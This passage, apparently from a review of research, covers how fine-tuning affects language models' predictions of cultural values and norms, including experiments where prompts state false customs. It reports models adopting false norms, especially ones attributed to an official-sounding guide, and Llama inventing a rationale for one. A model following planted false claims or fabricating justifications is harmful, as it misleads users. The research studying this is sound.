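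A larger benchmark suggests that tuning contributes to the problem. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict how people's answers are distributed in 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and opinion surveys. Across 13 pairs of base and chat models, tuning improved predictions where people agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. The correlation between the gain from tuning and the level of disagreement was −0.942. For questions with two options, tuning stopped helping when answers were split more evenly than roughly 76 to 24.

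Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the chat models to state percentages, so the predictions are not strictly comparable. They had found that stated percentages worked better for chat models, so the method is unlikely to be why chat models did worse on divisive questions. But evenly spread answers do give base models an easy advantage on these questions, as in OpinionQA.

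Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied the structure of agreement within ten countries, using World Values Survey data and a method from anthropology that estimates how far a group shares one set of answers. The models' answers often showed either no coherent consensus or far more agreement than those of the people they were meant to represent.

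## Fine-tuning on survey answers: closer averages, fewer differences

Several studies have trained models on answers to the World Values Survey to make them more accurate about other countries. The models' answers usually moved closer to people's on average, but their answers for different countries and different people often became more alike. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of variation is inherent in fine-tuning or comes mostly from how they train the models and how they read and score the models' answers.

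### Teaching GPT-2 the views of 55 countries

Ramezani and Xu first tested several English-language models on 19 moral topics from the World Values Survey, covering 55 countries, and eight from a 2013 Pew survey, covering 40. GPT-3 did best. Its log-probability scores correlated at 0.411 with the national averages in the first survey and 0.503 with those in the second. (They treat GPT-3 as a pre-trained model, but they used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned with SFT.)

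Much of this accuracy came from capturing differences between topics rather than between countries. When the prompt named no country, GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey was still 0.346, since people nearly everywhere condemn violence more than divorce. Some of its errors made countries look too similar. Compared with survey respondents, it rated abortion and casual sex as more acceptable in non-Western countries, and homosexuality and divorce as less acceptable in rich Western ones. It also overstated how acceptable political violence and wife-beating are in non-Western countries, which looks more like a stereotype.

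Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on sentences that each reported one respondent's answer, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable". They used 100 respondents for each topic in each country, which gave about 82,000 training sentences for the World Values Survey, and trained the model on them for one pass. They held back some of the data in three ways to test how far the learning carried over. The figures are correlations with the real averages.

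| Held back for testing | World Values Survey, before | After | Pew, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of topic and country | 0.271 | 0.832 | 0.204 | 0.818 |
| Whole countries | 0.225 | 0.759 | 0.055 | 0.764 |
| Whole topics | 0.286 | 0.508 | −0.146 | 0.733 |

The test on new countries is easier than it looks, because a model that has learned from 44 other countries that people mind bribery more than divorce will do fairly well on the 45th without any information about that country. New topics are a harder test. The correlation on them was only 0.508 for the World Values Survey, and the 0.733 for Pew is based on just two topics.

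The fine-tuned model also became better at predicting which topics divide countries most. The correlation between the real and predicted standard deviations across countries rose from 0.579 to 0.893. But halving every predicted difference between countries would leave this correlation unchanged, so the result does not rule out that fine-tuning shrank those differences.

Training on survey answers made GPT-2's scores match the moral ratings of English-speaking online workers less closely. The correlation fell from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.72 after training on the World Values Survey, and to between 0.61 and 0.67 after training on Pew. Ramezani and Xu describe this as a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of English-speaking norms, but ordinary forgetting may explain it better. Nearly every society shares many of the workers' norms, such as not killing people, so learning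 about other countries should not make a model worse at judging them. Training on a few topics in a single sentence pattern could have that effect, and Kiehne and colleagues saw similar losses after training on a task with no obvious moral content.

### A score for accuracy and a score for differences

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, directly measured how fine-tuning changes the differences. They applied SFT to six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, nearly all already chat models, using World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan, Bolivia and the United States. Each prompt described a persona by country, region, sex, age, education, social class and marital status, and told the model to choose one option as that person would.

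The 31 questions are mostly about trust, institutions and politics. None comes from the survey's block on what is justifiable, so the experiment is about values more than norms.

Both of the study's scores use the same measure of how similar two answers, $a$ and $b$, are. For a question with $N$ ordered options it is

$$S(a,b)=1-\frac{|a-b|}{N-1}$$

When the options have no order, $S$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the real respondent's answer:

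$$\mathcal{A}=\mathbb{E}\big[S(\text{model's answer},\ \text{person's answer})\big]$$

The diversity score compares the model's answers with each other. It is the average dissimilarity between its answers for two personas, $i$ and $j$, from different countries:

$$\mathcal{D}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-S(\text{answer for } i,\ \text{answer for } j)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues multiply both scores by 100. Suppose three people rate how often it is acceptable to arrive an hour late for dinner, where 1 means always, 2 sometimes, 3 rarely and 4 never.

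| Persona from | Person's answer | Starting model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Uruguay | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Russia | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The starting model is two steps off for the Nigerian and one step off for the others, so its similarities are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and its alignment is 56. After SFT, the similarities are 2/3, 1 and 2/3, and alignment rises to 78. The answers of the three pairs of people differ by one, two and one steps, so their diversity is 44. The starting model's diversity is also 44, but the fine-tuned model's is 0.

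The starting model got the maximum diversity score even though it predicted that the Nigerian would be the strictest of the three people instead of the most relaxed. A high diversity score therefore doesn't show that a model can predict how countries differ. The definitions also don't force a trade-off between alignment and diversity, because a model that predicted all three people correctly would score 100 on alignment and 44 on diversity.

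### Six models settle on single answers

Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 2 and 11.9 for Mistral. Diversity fell in all of them.

| Model | Diversity before | After SFT on 14 countries | After SFT without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
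| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| People | 37.9 | | |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to majority anchoring, meaning that a fine-tuned model gives the most common human answer whichever person it is meant to represent. As evidence, they report that the models used between 2.1 and 2.7 different options per question before supervised fine-tuning and between 1.1 and 1.7 after it, compared with 3.6 for people. The share of answers that matched the most common human choice also rose, from about 40% to between 48% and 58%, compared with 50% for people.

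The first count is strong evidence that the models settled on single answers. The second is much weaker evidence that they settled on the majority's. A model that always gave the most common answer would match it 100% of the time. Gemma used barely more than one option per question after SFT but matched the most common choice in only 47.6% of cases, so on roughly half of the questions it must have settled on something else. (If the study worked out the most common choice separately for each country, some of the shortfall comes from countries whose majorities differ.)

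The study's examples are also mixed. On a question about how often people attend religious services, most fine-tuned models favoured the most popular of the seven options, which 39% of people had chosen. But Qwen3, trained without data from the United States and Australia, favoured an option that only 6% had chosen.

On questions with ordered options, the models sometimes moved to a moderate answer instead. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer works well because it is close to what most people say.

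The figures don't support that. A majority of respondents said "somewhat", while 26.9% said "not very much", 15.4% "not at all" and about 4% "completely". Even with credit for near misses, always answering "somewhat" would give a higher average similarity (0.79) than always answering "not very much" (0.74). The training data may be the reason. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose training respondents whose answers varied, so the most common answer in training may not have been the most common one in the survey.

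The version without the United States and Australia tested whether mainstream Western answers were crowding out the rest. Diversity was lower in four models and slightly higher in the two Llama models, so those two countries did not cause the flattening.

Leaving out the United States and Australia did not help a poorly matched group of Nigerian respondents either. With all 14 countries in training, alignment with this group rose in three models and fell in three, most sharply in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. Without those two countries, it fell in all six. Zhang and colleagues see a risk that fine-tuning marginalises minorities. However, they picked this group because the models matched it worst, and a group chosen that way will tend to score badly even if the models match the average Nigerian no worse than before.

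### Low rank, or one answer per prompt

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning keeps the most prominent cultural information and drops the rest because pre-training leaves only a narrow space for later changes to the network. Earlier research found that training tends to favour low-rank solutions, which are simpler. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can vary.

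They tested this by recording the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, then pooling them across questions. In most cases, less than 10% of the starting model's pool remained in use after SFT. The fine-tuned models also used new neurons, but typically fewer than half as many as were in the starting model's pool.

Counting active neurons does not measure rank, though, and the direction of causation is unclear. A model that has learned to give everyone the same answer might use fewer neurons as a result. The study also has no control, such as a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which might show just as large a change. Zhang and colleagues call the analysis an interpretation, not a rigorous causal test.

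A simpler explanation starts with the study's use of greedy decoding, which gives only a model's most probable answer to each prompt. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries answer "yes" to a question and 40% "no", and the personas don't indicate who will give which answer. A model that has learned these proportions exactly and answers at random according to them matches a randomly chosen person 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), and its answers for two personas differ 48% of the time. With greedy decoding, the same model always answers "yes", which raises its alignment from 52 to 60 and lowers its diversity from 48 to 0.

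In this example, the model's knowledge has not changed and the two countries never differed. People would still score 48 for diversity, because the measure compares individuals and so counts ordinary disagreement as cultural difference. The real figure of 37.9 also includes some of this disagreement, so a model that gives its best guess for each persona should not be expected to reach it.

The starting models also used greedy decoding, but their most probable answer varied more with the persona. Their lower alignment shows that much of this variation was wrong. During SFT, a model learns that age and marital status are weak predictors of trust in the United Nations, so one answer becomes the best guess for nearly everyone.

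Ziaei found that always giving the most common answer to each of six survey questions was right 52.6% of the time, level with GPT-4o. Always giving each country's most common answer was right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, even though it gives everyone in a country the same answer to a question. When Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B by reinforcement learning and rewarded each answer according to how many people had given it, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human level to 21%. This reward is highest when a model always gives the most popular answer, rather than when it matches the distribution of people's answers.

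### When the spread comes back

If decoding is the main problem, the variety should still be there in the probabilities. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, looked at those. They applied SFT to four small chat models, using answers from the World Values Survey and two American surveys, and read the probability of every option instead of taking the top one. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

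$$C(q)=\sum_a q(a)^2$$

Here $q(a)$ is the probability of option $a$. The ratio of the model's $C$ to the human $C$ is 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, and 2 when the model has half as many effective choices.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all three were least varied on the World Values Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

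There is a mathematical reason to expect this. The SFT loss on survey answers is lowest when the model's probabilities equal people's, and Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the human distribution. As training brings the divergence towards zero, the gap in variety has to close too.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can at first make a model's answers more concentrated than they should be. If a group is split evenly but two small samples from it split 70 to 30 and 30 to 70, a model fitted to either sample will have a $C$ of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Averaging the two models cancels the errors in the split, but each model is still too concentrated. In the experiment, the model that started closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one American survey before it recovered.

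Zhang and colleagues trained for a single pass (one epoch) through 24,324 examples. That is well above 3,000, but the examples contain about 8,100 different answers from 280 people, with each answer repeated for three wordings of its question. With 20 people per country, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points when a country splits evenly on a question. Many of the differences between countries in the training data would therefore have been noise, and one pass may not have been enough to learn the real ones. So the small dataset is a better explanation for the loss of differences between countries than for the loss of variety overall.

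The results also count against the low-rank hypothesis. Skobelev and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small, low-rank correction to them. If low-rank updates were enough to destroy variety, LoRA should have destroyed it. The evidence is incomplete because they measured variety within a group, such as women of a certain age and education in one country. A model could get that variety right while giving every country the same distribution.

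Ziaei's findings complicate the decoding explanation. Two models fine-tuned on the survey with DPO gave nearly the same answers when Ziaei sampled from their full probabilities instead of taking the top answer, so the probabilities themselves had narrowed. In the larger model, a version of Tulu 3, sampling changed only 3.7% of answers and raised the spread from 50% to 51% of the human level. The training method may explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results, since DPO rewards widening the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, whereas SFT trains a model to match the proportions in the data. Qwen's spread fell by 0.11 with DPO and by only 0.05 with SFT. Ziaei did not run the sampling test on the SFT version, which would have been the closest comparison with Zhang and colleagues' models.

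The loss of spread also varied widely by country. The fine-tuned Tulu model kept between 70% and 87% of the human spread for Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 25% for Kenya, 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria. Ziaei estimates that a model giving the best single guess for each persona would keep about 31% on average, so having one answer per prompt cannot explain the whole loss for the African countries. Most of the gap between the five Western countries and the other seven existed before the survey training. Base Llama 3.1 70B had the same spread for both groups, but after the SFT stage of chat tuning the model had 81% of the human spread for the Western countries and 43% for the others. Fine-tuning on the survey lowered these figures to 76% and 33%.

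One of Ziaei's questions, whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, is a social norm judgement in the full sense. The fine-tuned Tulu model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. Most people say this, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o gave the same uniform answer without any survey training, so chat tuning may have been enough to produce it. Few people would object to this answer as the model's own judgement, but it is a wrong prediction for many of the Kenyan respondents.

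These studies suggest that SFT on survey answers does not have to flatten a model's probabilities, but that taking one greedy answer per persona makes the flattening look worse than it is. It is still unclear whether real differences between countries survive fine-tuning. Researchers could largely settle this by averaging the option probabilities of Zhang and colleagues' models by country and comparing the gaps between countries with those in the survey.

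### Adding encyclopedia articles and norm stories

Other researchers have tried to preserve differences between cultures by changing the training data. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate LoRA correction, called an adapter, for each of ten cultures defined by language and region. The Arabic adapter, for example, used data from Iraq and Jordan. The training data came from the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles about each culture, NormAd's etiquette stories, or a mixture of these.

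They then tested every adapter on every culture's data. The task was to decide whether a text was offensive by local standards, with 68,607 texts in all. Their score for distinctiveness, C-Dist, is

$$\text{C-Dist}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cultures and $M_{j,i}$ is the F1 score of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s texts. If the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the best adapter on those texts scores 40, Korea contributes 0.9. The score is 1 when every culture's own adapter does best.

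| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

All three are chat models. Adding NormAd raised each model's score, though only Llama's rose much. Adding Wikipedia made little difference, and combining all three sources gave Gemma and Qwen their lowest scores. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone tends to homogenise cultures and that narratives, especially concrete stories about conduct, help keep them distinct.

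C-Dist can't really support a conclusion about homogenisation, because identical adapters and perfectly specialised ones both get the top score. If all ten adapters were identical, they would get the same F1 score on Korean texts, so Korea would contribute 1, as would every other culture. Llama's low scores do show that adapters for other cultures often did better than a culture's own, so survey training gave it little useful knowledge of local standards. But Qwen's high scores might mean either that its adapters specialised or that they barely differed.

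Some of the gains also had little to do with culture. On the offensiveness task, Llama's F1 score rose from 29.6 with survey data to 40.9 with NormAd added, while Gemma's rose by less than one point and Qwen's fell slightly. Survey training had already cut Llama's share of unusable answers from 21% to 11% without improving its classifications overall.

When the researchers trained Gemma on stories or articles alone, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to about 8, compared with 45 after survey training. Guessing among the four options would score higher, so Gemma had probably stopped answering in the required form. Adilazuarda and colleagues gave the same explanation in an earlier version of the paper. After training on the survey and NormAd together, Gemma scored 55, perhaps because the survey's questions gave it continued practice in choosing an option.

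### Training on simulated conversations

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on simulated conversations instead of survey answers. This brought the model's answers closer to the survey's in all five countries and improved its predictions of individuals. With 1,000 personas per country, the accuracy of those predictions rose from 31.6% to 39.7%.

To find out whether the social content mattered, they kept the settings and characters but replaced the dialogue with mathematics problems. The divergence from the survey still fell, by about a fifth as much as with the real conversations, and accuracy rose by about one point. Most of the improvement therefore came from the conversations and their labels. Training on both worked best, since the dialogue alone gave about a third of the reduction in divergence and the labelled intentions alone gave none.

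The divergence fell by less than half as much when the teacher model that wrote the conversations was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues point to a smaller dataset after filtering and to flaws in the text, such as mixed languages.

Part of the gain may come from fewer refusals. The researchers counted a refusal as an extra answer that no respondent had given, so a model that refused less often would score better even if its estimates of each country's answers stayed the same.

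These results are weaker evidence about differences between countries. Liu and colleagues used KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model that never gives an answer many people give, so a collapse onto one option per question would probably have made the scores worse. The improvement is therefore some evidence that variety within each country survived. But the study compared the model's answers for each country only with that country's survey results. The scores would also have improved if training had moved the answers for all five countries towards one shared distribution that fitted each country a little better than before. The answers Liu and colleagues collected are enough to check this. One could measure the distance between the model's answers for, say, Japan and Mexico before and after training, and compare both distances with the one in the survey.

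## Teaching norms by fine-tuning, and what the model does with a false one

Training on survey answers teaches a model what people in a country tend to think, but not how a dinner guest there should behave. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models directly on good answers to etiquette questions. The models then gave better advice but also became much more likely to follow a false statement about a country's customs. Adding false statements to the training data largely fixed this, though it made the models worse at respecting what people in a scenario had asked for.

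### One birthday present in eight versions

The study's benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, a guide that NormAd also used. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted them and wrote a situation for each one without naming the country. It also wrote a true statement of the norm, a false statement of the opposite, and two possible answers.

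In an Indonesian example, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The documented norm is not to open gifts immediately, so the right answer is to set the present aside. If the prompt gives only the situation, opening the present at once is a sensible answer. If the prompt adds that the party is in Indonesia, the model has to recall the custom. If it states the true norm, the model only has to apply it. In the hardest version, the prompt names Indonesia but says that people there open gifts immediately, so the model has to notice that the claim is wrong.

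For 3,495 scenarios, the prompt can also include a value. In a Thai example about giving feedback on a colleague's flawed plan, the value is that it is important to avoid harming or offending others.

Arif and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B in two ways. In the forced choice, the model picked one of the two answers. In free advice, it answered in its own words, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, then the percentage of matching advice.

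| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
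| All three (country, value and true norm) | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

### Choosing the right behaviour and advising it

When told only the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases but advised it in only 58.2% to 74.5%. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well a model advises people.

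Chance could account for much of this gap. With two options, a model that could identify the custom in 51% of cases and picked at random in the rest would score 75.6%, as Llama did. By the same calculation, Gemma could identify about 67% of the customs and Qwen 75%, close to how often they gave the right advice. But chance can't explain why Gemma, given only the value, chose correctly 94.1% of the time and gave matching advice only 60.8% of the time. The two options probably helped by showing which behaviour the question was about.

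Free-form advice can also leave out the documented behaviour without being wrong. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, but not the documented norm of spending time with family. Of 60 sampled answers that the judges had marked as partly matching, 36 were accurate about the country but left out the documented behaviour.

The gap matters more when a mistake could cause offence. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often identified a taboo correctly but failed to act on that knowledge.

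When the prompt named no country, the models defaulted to Anglophone norms. Their advice matched the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22–26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7–9 points. Of 45 sampled answers that missed another country's norm, 44 recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with it, such as using first names or giving every opinion equal weight regardless of age.

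The models' internal states showed the same default. In all three models, naming the United States changed the state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it tended to improve the advice, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

### When the prompt states a false norm

When the prompt gave the country and a false norm, 17.6% of Llama's advice, 16.2% of Gemma's and 42.9% of Qwen's matched the documented norm. All three models matched it more often when the prompt gave no cultural information. In the forced choice, they did worse than random guessing.

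The same tendency to follow a stated norm also produced their high scores when the norm was true. When a norm contradicted its own answer, Llama adopted the norm in 85% of cases if it was true and 74% if it was false. The figures for Gemma were 85% and 77%. Only Qwen clearly distinguished true norms from false ones, at 85% and 49%. NormAd's rule-of-thumb condition cannot reveal this weakness because it supplies only true rules.

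A model might reasonably treat the false norm as a premise of the exercise, and Qwen often did. One of its answers about Egypt described the real custom and then noted that the prompt overrode it. Llama more often presented the false norm as fact, and its forced-choice answers sometimes included a made-up reason for the norm. For example, it generated the explanation that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean.

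Arif and colleagues tested what makes a model accept a false norm by keeping the norm's wording the same and changing how the prompt presented it. The figures are the percentage of answers that still gave the documented behaviour.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| No source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
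| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Stated ahead of the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the claim had an official-sounding source. That is a concern for chatbots that look things up, because a mistake in a retrieved travel guide would also come with an official-sounding source.

The models did much better when the user expressed doubt about the false norm. Qwen then gave the documented behaviour in 91% of cases, compared with about 75% when it had only the country's name. This doesn't show that the models checked the claim, because a false norm reveals which behaviour is at issue, and a model that simply reverses it will often be right even if it has learned nothing about the custom. The study did not add the same doubt to true norms, so it doesn't show whether the models would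 have rejected those too.

Larger models also accept false claims about norms. For *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to assess 5,671 statements that misrepresented whom a norm applies to. Each statement presented a local custom as a universal duty, presented a universal protection as local, or attributed a custom to the wrong country. Excluding one model that systematically refused the task, the models accepted the mistake or gave other incorrect guidance in 29% to 51% of cases. Six models classified norms as universal or local with at least 97% accuracy but still failed on 40% to 42% of the statements.

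These failure rates may be too high, because some of the "false" statements could be true. About two-fifths of the "false" statements attribute a custom to another country in the same region, where people may share it. The taboo on standing chopsticks upright in rice, which the benchmark lists as Chinese, also exists in Japan.

### Tracing the false norm through the model

A model that follows a false norm may not have learned the real one, or may have learned it but follow the false one anyway. To find out which, Arif and colleagues examined and altered the models' internal computations.

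They started with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state. At each layer of the network, every token has a state, a long list of numbers. The probe used the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the answer would resist the false norm by still giving the documented behaviour. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen resisting case above a randomly chosen non-resisting one, where guessing scores 0.5.

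The probe scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The outcome was therefore largely predictable before the model began its answer. The probe did almost as well on the cases where the model had given the right advice from the country alone, so it was detecting more than whether the model knew the custom.

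They next looked for signs that a model compares the norm with the country, using the part of the state that appears only when both are present:

$$I_n=h_{\text{country}+n}-h_{\text{country}}-h_n+h_{\varnothing}$$

Here $h$ is the state after a prompt with the country and norm $n$, with only one of them, or with neither ($\varnothing$). If a model simply added the effect of "Indonesia" to the effect of "people open gifts immediately", $I_n$ would be zero. The researchers found the average difference in $I_n$ between true and false norms and measured how strongly each case showed it. All three models showed some of this "conflict signal", but it predicted resistance fairly well in Qwen (0.73) and hardly at all in Llama and Gemma (0.575 for both).

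A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects, so the researchers next blocked the attention links that carry information from the false norm to the answer, leaving the rest of the prompt available. Resistance rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, almost exactly the rates when no norm was stated.

Blocking the norm only in layers 12–15 of Llama's 32 produced 73% of that improvement, and blocking it only in layers 18–23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers had almost no effect. Blocking the country or an equally long piece of the situation also had almost no effect. Eight attention heads accounted for nearly all of the band's effect in Llama, while the effect in Gemma was more spread out.

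Most of Qwen's layers have no attention links that can be blocked this way, so the researchers instead erased the norm by replacing the states at its tokens, after a chosen layer, with the average state of the situation's tokens. Erasing the norm after layer 24 of 64 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%. Erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance only to 54.5%, because most of the information had moved elsewhere by then. True and false norms took effect at about the same depth in all three models.

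The last step was to split the cases by whether the model had given the right advice when given only the country. If the model still has the knowledge, removing the norm should restore the right answer mainly in the cases it had answered correctly.

| Percentage giving the documented behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the custom: false norm present | 25.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
| Knew the custom: norm blocked or erased | 88.9 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
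| Did not know it: false norm present | 7.3 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Did not know it: norm blocked or erased | 13.9 | 25.8 | 22.9 |

One would expect this pattern if the false norm overrides the model's knowledge without removing it. Part of the result follows from the experiment's design, because a model without access to the norm is answering nearly the same prompt as before, and a sentence in a prompt cannot change the model's weights. The more informative findings are that a few middle layers account for most of the effect and that Llama and Gemma detect the conflict but hardly use it.

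Arif and colleagues conclude that more cultural knowledge would not fix the problem, though judging by their data it would help somewhat. Knowledge of the custom was the strongest predictor of resistance and more than tripled the odds in every model. But even with that knowledge, Llama and Gemma resisted only about a quarter of the time.

### What SFT on good answers taught

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a reference answer to each of 5,984 scenarios, with access to the documented norm. Arif and colleagues then applied SFT to the three chat models, using prompts that named only the country. They trained a second version of each model on these prompts and on prompts with values, true norms and false norms. When the norm was false, the reference answer corrected it. The training data excluded eight countries, including Indonesia.

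The table gives the percentage of free advice that matched the documented norm, averaged over the two judges.

| Model | Training | Country | Country and true norm | Country and false norm | False norm, unseen countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama | SFT | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama | SFT with false norms | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Gemma | None | 63.9 | 93.5 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
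| Gemma | SFT | 73.9 | 99.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma | SFT with false norms | 71.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen | None | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen | SFT | 78.2 | 100.0 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen | SFT with false norms | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 93.4 |

Plain SFT improved the advice the models gave when told only the country. The gains were 11.2 points for Llama, 7.7 for Gemma and 2.6 for Qwen with the Gemma judge, and 12.5, 12.2 and 6.4 with the Qwen judge. But resistance to false norms fell to between 3.9% and 15.3%.

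These models were trained without stated norms, yet they became more likely to follow them. A likely reason is the form of the reference answers. The instructions required each answer to state what people in the country expect and then derive the recommendation from that. A model that has learned this form starts from an expectation, and a norm in the prompt supplies one whether or not the norm is true.

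Arif and colleagues say the result shows that teaching a model more about a country makes it easier to mislead. However, much of what the models learned may not have been specific to any country. In the eight unseen countries, the advice improved by 6.8 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma and 3.6 for Qwen, more than half the improvement in the countries used for training.

Llama's results without a country name support the same conclusion. When the prompt contained only the situation, SFT raised the share of matching advice from 43.1% to 64.6%. Naming the country added about 16 points on the same test scenarios before training, but only about four afterwards. Llama seems to have learned a new general default that fits the documented norms better. Similarly, survey training brought models closer to people's answers on average while reducing the differences between countries.

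### What training on false norms adds

When the training data included false norms, resistance rose to between 85% and 93%, including in the unseen countries. But the models also followed true norms less often than before training, by 4.0 to 6.7 points depending on the model and judge.

Training also changed the models internally. The conflict signal distinguished false norms from true ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 before training. Erasing a false norm changed the answer's probability much less than before, so the models were relying less on the norm.

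The tuned models did better with a false norm than with no norm. Llama's advice was right 85.4% of the time when the prompt misstated the custom, but only 70.1% when it just named the country. This is probably again because every false norm reverses the documented one, so a model that identifies it as false can derive the right answer from it.

Llama may be able to recognise a false norm without being given the country. When the researchers removed the country from the prompt, the tuned Llama still gave the documented behaviour in 80.4% of cases with a false norm and 80.0% with a true one. Without a country, "people open gifts immediately" is neither true nor false, so the model must have been using other clues, such as the wording of the machine-written statements or the kinds of customs that guidebooks usually record. Many of the false norms, like the one about gifts, also resemble the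 Anglophone default.

A stricter test would use the same sentence for countries where it is true and countries where it is false. For example, the model should correct a user who says "People open gifts immediately" when asking about Indonesia, but not one who says it when asking about a country with that custom. If the model corrected both, training would have taught it to reject a type of statement rather than to check the claim against its information about the country.

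### When a user's account should win

Training with false norms also made the models less likely to recommend doing what a person in the scenario had asked. Arif and colleagues turned the false norms into personal requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Llama recommended doing what the person asked in 74.9% of cases before training and 25.6% after. Gemma's rate dropped from 83.7% to 36.0%, and Qwen's from 84.1% to 21.0%.

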